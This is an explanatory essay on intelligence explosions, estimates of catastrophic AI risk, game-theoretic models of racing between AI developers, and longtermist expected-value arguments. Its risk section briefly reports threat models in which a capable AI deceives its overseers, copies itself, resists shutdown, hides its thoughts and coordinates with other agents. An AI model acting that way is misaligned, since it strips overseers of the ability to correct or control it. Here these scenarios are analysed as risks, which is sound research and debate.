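# Catastrophic risk from an intelligence explosion and the ethics of competitive AI development

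## What an intelligence explosion is, what could go wrong, and how moral theories differ

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, so that capabilities rise faster and faster. People hope or fear that it will lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Developers, the companies and states that build the most capable AI systems, are competing to reach it, and some of their own researchers think the result could kill everyone. May anyone risk other people's lives because a rival might do so anyway? Moral philosophers have long argued about risk to others, mostly with drivers, doctors and factories in mind, and their theories differ. What those theories imply about AI depends partly on how the loop works and how likely it is to keep accelerating.

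### The feedback loop

The statistician I. J. Good described the loop in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual activities would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could then build an even better one. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make", provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

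In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) sets out the premises that there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The last step rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He notes that this could fail if, for example, a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on. The machines would keep improving but never get more than about 21% above their starting point. A steady 10% gain per generation would bring a hundredfold increase in forty-nine generations.

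The argument also did not require intelligence to be one measurable thing. It works for any skill that makes a system better at building systems with more of that skill, and programming was one of Chalmers's examples. He thought the most likely obstacle was that something would stop the machines or their makers from using these abilities, such as a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. The subject raises ethical questions because people could make that decision.

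Later writers have replaced the proportionality thesis with a quantity they can try to measure, the returns to research. This is the number of times the AI's research efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Suppose AI systems do all of a developer's research on a fixed stock of chips, and need a year to double their own efficiency. The same chips then supply twice as much research labour, but the next doubling takes more work than the last because the easy ideas have gone. It will be faster than the last only if it takes less than twice as much work.

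| Work for each doubling, compared with the one before | Returns to research | Years that successive doublings take | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 1.7 | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 … | Progress accelerates; the endless series adds up to 4 years |
| 2 times as much | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 … | Steady exponential growth |
| 3 times as much | 0.63 | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 … | Progress fizzles |

An infinite number of doublings in four years will not happen, and Toby Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* where the mathematics goes wrong. The usual equation sets the speed of progress at *kA^r*, where *A* is the AI's ability and *k* is a constant. If the exponent *r* is above one, the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. But the equation treats improvement as continuous, while real systems improve in rounds, each of which takes an amount of time Ord calls the generation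 time. Designing better pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-printing machines could take decades. Unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, the curve cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the gain per round. If the feedback loop is strong, Ord expects growth to be faster than exponential for a while, then exponential and fast, at machine speed, before it levels off at some unknown height.

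Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses data on recent progress to estimate whether the returns are above one. He splits the loop into efficiency, which is how much research a unit of computing power yields on tasks that AI can already do, and capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both need returns above one. Very efficient AI that cannot do the last few tasks has to wait for humans to do them, while AI that can do every task but grows no more efficient has to divide the same computing power among more tasks. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 on capability and 1.07 on efficiency, with a 95% interval for efficiency from 0.45 to 2.52. The loop sustained itself in 49% of his simulations.

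With returns of 1.07, each doubling in the table's arithmetic would take only about 4% less time than the one before. This meets the definition of an explosion, but the acceleration is gradual. At 2.52, each doubling would take about a third less time than the last, and at 0.45, more than twice as long. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for training runs and experiments, and a shortage of that computing power could stall the loop. It also holds the stock of chips fixed, which understates the acceleration.

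In late 2026, AI is already helping to develop better AI, with people still involved in the process. AI companies report that AI speeds up their internal research, though Tadepalli complains that each reports a different statistic and that there is no agreed measure. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see the crucial role that coding agents now play in AI engineering as an early stage of this feedback loop. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task, in skilled human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For the best models, that length has doubled every four to seven months. It is still an open question whether the loop could keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers.

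### The dispute over whether it will happen

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks the claim relies on growth assumptions that are far too strong. Growth would have to be fast and stay fast, but fast growth often slows. For example, a well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth and projected an infinite population by 2026.

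Ideas also get harder to find. Thorstad cites drug research, where a billion dollars bought more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, and Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the doubling only by spending vastly more on labour and capital. Bottlenecks can also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Energy, capital and the size of atoms set further limits. Intelligence also seems to grow much more slowly than hardware improves. The best circuits have 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent, and exponential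 increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess ratings.

His objection to Chalmers is narrower. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one example, the gap between what Turing could design and what an average person could. That example shows high returns at a single moment, the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

The point about Turing seems right, but some of the others are weaker than they appear. Thorstad acknowledges that the models already include diminishing returns, so the argument depends on how strongly returns diminish, and Tadepalli's estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The chess evidence depends on the scale used. Ord notes that the usual chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so one could describe the same record as exponential improvement. The bottleneck argument is harder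 to answer, because it needs only one step that is hard to speed up. Even then, the limit may not be very reassuring, because research that ran ten times faster would deliver a decade of progress every year, which Ord considers dangerous even without an explosion.

The main published reply takes a similar line. *Rebooting the singularity*, co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. When readers discussed the paper online, one objected that running two copies of a model is nothing like hiring two researchers, because the copies share every blind spot. Davidson's co-author responded by asking whether a laboratory would rather have ten copies of Ava, an imaginary star researcher, or the next ten engineers on its hiring list,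 who would on average be worse than she is. The critic granted that the first few copies would help, but predicted that a company staffed only by Avas would suffer from groupthink. Nobody has the data to settle this disagreement yet.

Researchers are divided as well. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) found that the median participant did not expect a rapid acceleration but gave it a substantial chance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports a median chance of 20% for explosive growth within two years of human-level AI. Thorstad's case makes a confident forecast of runaway growth hard to defend, but it doesn't make runaway growth so unlikely that a careful developer could ignore it.

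### What could go wrong

Safety researchers worry most about losing control of AI. A sufficiently capable system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently unless alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) becomes more robust. People could also misuse AI that they still control to design biological weapons or to cripple power grids and other infrastructure. Some writers think that whichever government or private group reaches superintelligence first could take over the world.

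These risks are catastrophic because they could cause harm on the scale of civilisation. Some are also existential, meaning they threaten human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

An explosion would make all of these routes more dangerous, for several reasons that Ord sets out. Capabilities would probably speed up more than safety research or society's ability to respond. One badly aligned system could corrupt every system it helps build. Bigger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the moderate harms of moderately powerful AI. A developer a few months ahead of its rivals could gain an enormous lead, which makes a winner-take-all contest more likely.

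### How likely people think it is

Estimates of the risk range from a fraction of 1% to near certainty, and they do not all describe the same event. Geoffrey Irving believes there is about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). Irving is a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. He claims no precision, according to a summary of his essay in *Media Monitor* (2026). He argues that a superintelligent system would need only skills in hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts and coordinating with other agents, and that companies already train for very similar abilities.

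In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* reports that he called the risk from present models low but worried about AI that builds a smarter version of itself, a process he said "is happening faster than we thought".

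Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a broader category than extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports views at both extremes. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

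LeCun calls every such figure a wild guess, and Hinton says the same of his own. The economist and columnist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks "why not just make up a number". His complaint has merit, because there are no past superintelligences from which to estimate the risk. People who choose to work on AI safety also probably started out more worried than most, so their views are not a random sample of informed opinion.

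*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares experts' forecasts of a deadly global catastrophe from AI in two scenarios, which is more useful than any single number. The median expert gives a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. Both estimates may be badly off, but they come from the same group of experts, and forecasters on both sides explained the difference by saying that faster progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This is directly relevant to racing, which means giving up some safety to get ahead of rivals or avoid falling behind.

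### Four moral theories and a fast driver

As Axios observed, almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten risk of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. A smaller case helps show the possible reasons why. A courier drives at fifty miles an hour down a residential street because rival firms' drivers do and he wants to finish first. He hits nobody. On another day he drives the same way to deliver medicine that a dying patient needs within the hour.

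Consequentialists judge an act by how good its results are. When the results are uncertain, most of them use expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Delivering parcels early is not worth even a small chance of killing a child, but delivering the medicine may well be. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reasons this way in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, where he says that cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation.

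Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results, because they break a duty or violate somebody's right. On this view, the courier may not endanger people on the street just to deliver faster, because they never agreed to the risk. Even if he is carrying medicine for a stranger and the expected benefits outweigh the harms, a deontologist still asks whether he may put others at risk to help that stranger.

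Contractualists, following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether the courier could justify his driving to each person it affects, under a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. They compare objections one person at a time and do not add up small benefits across many people, so a thousand pleased customers cannot outweigh one resident's objection to a risk of death. But a patient who will die without the medicine may have a stronger objection to slow driving than a resident has to a tiny added risk.

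Virtue ethicists, whose tradition goes back to Aristotle, ask what a person of good character would do and what an act shows about the person who does it. The courier with the parcels is reckless, even though he was lucky enough to hit nobody. When he is carrying the medicine, he might be brave, or he might be reckless with a good excuse. That depends on whether he looked for a safer road and how honest he was with himself about why he was driving so fast.

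## How competition pushes developers to take risks

A courier who speeds because his rivals do may be reckless, but he has a coherent reason. If he alone slows down, he loses work and the street is barely safer. Developers talk about their rivals in much the same way. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps distinguish cases where this reasoning works from cases where it depends on a doubtful guess about the rival.

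### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the dominant strategy, meaning that each of the two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. But if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had. In an assurance game, a player does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. This game is also called the stag hunt, after a story about hunters who need each other to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. A hunter who doubts that the others will help catch the stag will hunt a hare instead.

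In an example with invented numbers, two developers each decide whether to race or hold back. A sole lead is worth 10, parity 6 and falling behind −10. The chance of catastrophe is zero if neither races, 5% if one does and 15% if both do. A developer's payoff is the value of its position minus its expected loss from catastrophe. If it would lose 20 in a catastrophe, its payoff from racing alone is 10 − (0.05 × 20) = 9.

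| What the developers do | Payoff to A if catastrophe costs 20 | Payoff to A if catastrophe costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Only A races | 9 | 5 |
| Only B races | −11 | −15 |
| Both race | 3 | −9 |

At a cost of 20, each developer does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (9 rather than 6) or races (3 rather than −11). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both held back. At a cost of 100, a developer that expects its rival to hold back does better to hold back too (6 rather than 5), but one that expects its rival to race still does better to race (−9 rather than −15). This is an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither developer gains by changing alone.

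Once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 80, racing is no longer always the better choice. Above 160, holding back is better even against a rival that races, because the second racer adds ten percentage points of risk, which outweighs the loss of position. Between 80 and 160, the better choice depends on how confident a developer is that its rival will hold back. At 100, it must be about 86% sure for restraint to be better, and at 150, about 22% sure.

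One developer who is less worried about catastrophe can lead both to race. If A puts the loss from catastrophe at 20 and B puts it at 100, A will race whatever B does, so B does best by racing too. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing language models, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. In the table, however, the same race is a prisoner's dilemma in one column and a stag hunt in the other, and only the loss from catastrophe differs.

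### How much safety a team gives up

Real developers mostly choose how many precautions to skip, rather than simply whether to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

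Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of the *n* teams cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to it, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut adds *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at *s = µ/(en)*, the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Safety falls with more rivals or more enmity, and rises with a larger *µ*, which means that skill counts for more relative to cutting corners.

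Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table below applies their formulas with *µ* set to 2, which means the largest possible gap in capability counts twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
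|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, knowing teams' capabilities makes disaster more likely. A team that knows it is weak has little hope of winning unless it cuts corners on safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead over the second team divided by its enmity, so it takes more risk when the second team is close behind. A team that knows no one's capability, including its own, can't tell whether it is weak or narrowly ahead. However, when enmity is low and capability counts for little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

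In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to their model's case of total ignorance, because teams knew their resources but not how hard the task was. Developers now publish test results with each new model, so they know much more about where they stand. The 2013 model doesn't show that they should keep more secrets, because its teams never make agreements, and an agreement to slow down needs some way for each side to check on the other. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder trust.

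### When a worse catastrophe deters nobody

In the 2013 model, enmity is what a team loses from a rival's success as a share of what it loses from a disaster. If a disaster comes to look worse and nothing else changes, enmity falls and teams take more care. Tan (2026), however, argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference late in a race.

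Tan's two players are states close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. The first to deploy pays an investment cost and takes the whole prize if the system is aligned. If it is misaligned, both states suffer the same ruin. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the prize is 20, the chance of alignment is 80%, the investment cost is 8 and ruin is a loss of 100 for each state. The state that deploys first expects 16 − 20 − 8 = −12. The state that waits gets no prize and still faces the ruin, so it expects −20. Each state therefore does better by deploying first than by letting the other do so, even though it expects a loss either way. If the loss from ruin is 1,000, the two figures become −192 and −200, and the gap between them is still 8.

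The expected loss from ruin appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them. A state with no rival would want a prize of at least 35 before it deployed, or 260 if the loss from ruin were 1,000. A state with a rival deploys for a prize of 10 whichever size the loss is. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so it has more reason not to start a war the more destructive that war would be. Tan expects even a limited AI disaster to change little, because the winner would still take everything.

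This argument assumes that waiting does not change the chance of catastrophe. Tan states this assumption explicitly, for a race in which the rival is already going as fast as it can. But suppose that a rival under less pressure would test its system for longer, raising its chance of alignment from 80% to 90%. The expected payoff from waiting would then be −10 rather than −20, which is better than the payoff from deploying. If catastrophe has a payoff of −1,000, the advantage of waiting is much larger, −100 against −192, so a worse catastrophe does deter deployment in this case. This possibility is hard to dismiss because, in Tan's own model, alignment becomes more likely the longer safety research continues.

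Beliefs about a rival can also give a state more reason to race. If a state thinks its rival's system has only a 70% chance of being aligned, waiting has a payoff of −30, and the more the state fears catastrophe, the more it wants to build first. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It resembles the claim that a developer may build a dangerous technology because somebody worse would otherwise build it.

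Tan compares his model with one that Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon built for the RAND Corporation in 2025. In the RAND model, players can still decide whether to start racing, and cooperation becomes stable once the risk outweighs what the first mover stands to gain, much as in the right-hand column of the first table. The two models conflict less than they seem to because they describe different stages, and it matters a great deal which stage developers are in.

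The winner-takes-all prize also encourages states to deploy early. If the loser in the example were guaranteed about 42% of the prize, neither state would deploy until the risk was worth taking for both states together. With an equal split, neither would have any reason to go first. Tan also considers making the first state to deploy an uncertified system forfeit a deposit. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of global ruin, which he concedes nobody could pay, but a smaller one would still narrow the region in which states deploy too early.

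The pressure to take risks grows with the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. They also find that spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts spending from safety to speed, so a merger could make everyone safer in some circumstances.

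### A race with human players

These models describe players who calculate. To see what people actually do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*).

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner, or either player in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk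 of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The main analysis covers 338 people. From the second round on, they chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that risk-taking in a separate gambling task would predict how they raced. The results supported neither prediction. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, took significantly more risks than the other two groups.

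The payoffs help to explain why people chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though it could bring a 90% chance of losing everything. In a nine-round race at the highest risk level, two players who always choose Safe tie and get 59 points each. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins outright, with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 points. A very small lead is therefore worth a lot, as it might be in a race to superintelligence. But the rival has the same incentive, and if both choose Unsafe every time, each can expect about 7 points.

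After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high after a rival had chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Falling behind was associated with more Unsafe choices only in a more complicated analysis, and only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. That association was statistically significant in just one of two versions of the analysis.

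The experiment also can't show that competition makes people take risks, because every participant had a rival. It is also weak evidence about real firms, which have boards, regulators and reputations to worry about, and much more than £2 at stake. Most importantly, a player's Unsafe choices could only trigger a setback for that player, whereas the main fear about AI is that it will harm everyone. People might be more careful when others would suffer, or they might care less about a danger they share with the rest of the world. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with language models as the players, keeps the rule that only winners bear the risk, so it can't settle this either.

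### Whether racing is in the racer's own interest

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. He argued that superintelligence would give whoever controls it a decisive military and economic advantage, and that an authoritarian state could use it to make its rule permanent. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as saying that the hope of an international safety treaty "seems fanciful". He also argued that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the critical moment and use part of that lead to work on alignment, while a country only just ahead of its rival could not.

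*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents two more arguments for racing before arguing against it. The first is that AGI, if it goes well, could cure diseases and make people much richer, and it is better to have those benefits sooner. The second is that safety researchers need powerful systems to study, and may one day hand much of their work to these systems, so slowing AI down might slow safety research too.

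The argument about a comfortable lead is the strongest of these, and the 2013 model gives it some support. When capabilities are public, the further ahead the top team is, the more precautions it can take without losing its lead. But teams in that model get their lead by luck, whereas a country that races for one has to skip precautions and gives its rival a reason to do the same.

Rendall and colleagues question Aschenbrenner's apparent assumption that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it, and could then make China accept its terms. He also assumes that the US government would care enough to use its lead to work on safety, but they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. An American monopoly could also help a dictator at home.

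They name three dangers in a race between the two countries. The first is that the country that starts the race may lose it. The second is that the race may set off a war, because faster automation would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a motive to strike first. The two countries could already fight in Taiwan, which supplies many of the world's advanced chips. The third danger, which is new in the history of arms races, is that the winner may lose control of the AI, to everyone's loss.

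Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this kind of worry in a step-by-step argument that racing is bad for the state that races. They start from a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Their argument relies only on the order of these payoffs, not on their exact values.

The first change lowers the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely and aligning the first AGI prevents only one of them. Alignment does not stop a preventive war, misuse by whoever controls the AI, or a gradual handover of power to machines, a process that each company and country has reasons to speed up. A race also gives laws and institutions less time to adapt. It undermines safety research too, because if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with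 each generation of systems before the next one arrives. Even a test that finds a dangerous model is of little use if the developer feels unable to stop.

The value assigned to racing alone then falls from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. A slight lead in AI might not be enough, and a large lead is hard to keep. Many analysts put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only at the top level could they keep out the most capable state hackers. A rival can catch up by stealing a model, and if it can't steal one, it might sabotage or bomb a data centre. An intelligence explosion could produce a huge lead very quickly, but would also make it more likely that no human controls the result.

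Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because states that cooperate can make the technology safer and reduce the risk of war. The result is an assurance game, in which a state does best to hold back if its rival also holds back.

Racing still dominates after the first change, and after the second, a state that races still does at least as well as one that holds back, whatever its rival does. The conclusion therefore seems to depend mostly on the last step, and so on how much states can gain from cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't try to estimate how likely states are to cooperate, but they may also concede too much to the case for racing, because a state that races alone can cause a catastrophe too. In the first example, a 5% chance of catastrophe was enough to make holding back the best response to a rival that holds back, once the harm from the catastrophe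 was set above 80. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, but leave this out of their numbers.

They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, which is where the case for racing is strongest. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that starting to race makes the other side more likely to do so. In 2025 they thought that states were not yet racing to build AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open to download. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still found it far from clear that China was trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies with an interest in it, and Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling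 advanced chips to China, which would be a strange policy during a race. Still, Donald Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Chinese officials could take as a sign that the United States is racing.

This evidence is about states and applies only partly to companies. A company that falls behind can lose its investors and its best researchers even if nobody comes close to dominating the world. Its managers might fully accept that a race is dangerous and still expect to be worse off if they alone slowed down.

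### Who is at fault

Suppose both developers in the prisoner's dilemma from the first example race, creating a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the catastrophe happens. Neither wanted it, but each can point out that racing was the better choice given what the other was doing, and that if it had held back, it would have fallen behind and the world would still have faced a 5% risk.

Blame is hard to divide between A and B according to how much difference each one made. If either had held back, the risk would have been ten percentage points lower. Those two differences add up to twenty points, which is more than the whole risk.

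Calling the choice to race "reasonable" is also questionable because the payoffs in the table belong to the two developers, and the deaths of other people count only as a cost to them. In the assurance game, a developer that races also relies on its belief that its rival will race. It may have done very little to check that belief or to earn the trust that would have made restraint safe, and it may have had commercial reasons for wanting the belief to be true. Unless a developer can do something seriously wrong while making the best available choice for itself, two developers can cause a catastrophe that is nobody's fault.

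## Counting future generations in the expected value

Two developers in a race can each make the best choice for themselves while ignoring nearly everyone who would die in a catastrophe. Consequentialists count all of those people. Consequentialists who hold the impersonal view, that good lives count equally whether or not the people would exist anyway, also count everyone who would have lived later. These future people could outnumber those alive today by more than a million to one.

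### The argument from future lives

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. The first would kill billions, and recovery would take centuries. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, though it would kill only slightly more people, because there would be no future generations.

An example with invented but modest numbers shows how much this could matter. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lives for a hundred years, there would be 10^16 future people. An action that cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10^16 × 10^−6 = 10^10 lives in expectation, or ten billion, which is more than the world's present population. Gowers's figure of eight million lives for a 0.1% cut counts only people alive now. With 10^16 future people, the same cut would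 save ten trillion lives in expectation.

The argument that reducing existential risk matters more than almost anything else has five premises:

1. Future lives will mostly be worth living.
2. A good life adds the same value whenever somebody lives it, and whether or not that person would have existed anyway.
3. The best act is the one with the highest expected value, however small the probabilities.
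4. If humanity survives the present danger, it will probably last for a very long time.
5. People can tell which acts make extinction less likely.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space settlement by more than ten million years. If ten billion people could live around each star in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose about 1% of a billion-year future, while extinction would lose all of it.

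He didn't think this required a narrow view of what makes life good. It also works for someone who values friendship, achievement or beauty, and it still holds with some discounting of the future, as long as a significant part of what matters keeps adding up as more people live. A person-affecting view rejects the second premise, and Bostrom's 2026 model of when to deploy superintelligence starts from such a view.

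### When the argument favours waiting

A one-year pause gives up one-billionth of a billion-year future, so on the impersonal view it is worthwhile if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion. The cures and wealth that AI might bring a year sooner hardly change the expected value.

Other existential risks affect how long it is best to wait before deploying superintelligence. Suppose that deploying it today would have a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and that each year of safety research reduces the remaining risk by a tenth. Suppose also that pandemics, wars and other dangers create a 0.1% existential risk every year, which aligned superintelligence would end. With these invented numbers, the best wait is about 22 years, which raises the chance of surviving both kinds of danger from 90% to about 97%. If the other dangers create a risk of 1% a year, the best wait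 is only one year.

A 1% annual risk would compound to 63% over a century. In 2020, Ord estimated the existential risk by 2100, including the risk from AI, at one in six. On an estimate like his, dangers other than AI give some reason to build superintelligence eventually but very little reason to rush.

A reckless rival could provide a stronger reason against pausing. Suppose a pause would cut a developer's own risk of catastrophe from 10% to 5%, but would also give a rival whose system has a 20% risk the chance to deploy first. If the probability that the rival does so is more than one in three, the pause makes catastrophe more likely overall. This comparison is the same whether the future holds 10^16 people or 10^30, because both options put the same future at stake. It depends instead on a few probabilities, which a developer that wants to race has an incentive to misjudge.

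### Tiny chances of enormous value

The third premise leads to strange results when the stakes are large enough. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then a slightly lower chance of a hundred, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only a thousandth of its value, so each seems well worth making. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and the person dies that night.

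Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has one of three unwelcome features. Under a reckless theory, a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than any certain good. Under a timid theory, a tiny drop in probability is sometimes not worth accepting, however much the payoff increases. Under the remaining theories, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Expected value theory is reckless if the value of an outcome has no upper limit.

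*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) uses the word "fanaticism" for roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 on preventing one death from malaria, or on research that has perhaps one chance in 10^100 of creating infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson admits that his own intuition is against the research, but he defends fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

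One argument against timidity starts with a machine that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer could change it to have a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. This is clearly an improvement. So is a second change that keeps the same probabilities but raises 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers 999 to 998. After a thousand such changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. If a timid theory implies that this machine is no better than the original, it also implies that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

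Timidity can also make distant events relevant to present choices. If total value has a ceiling, whether it is worth helping people today depends on how close the universe already is to that ceiling, and therefore on how well life went in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson shows that even timid theories that avoid this can make a choice depend on how uncertain a person is about ancient Egypt. He defended a version of this argument against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023).

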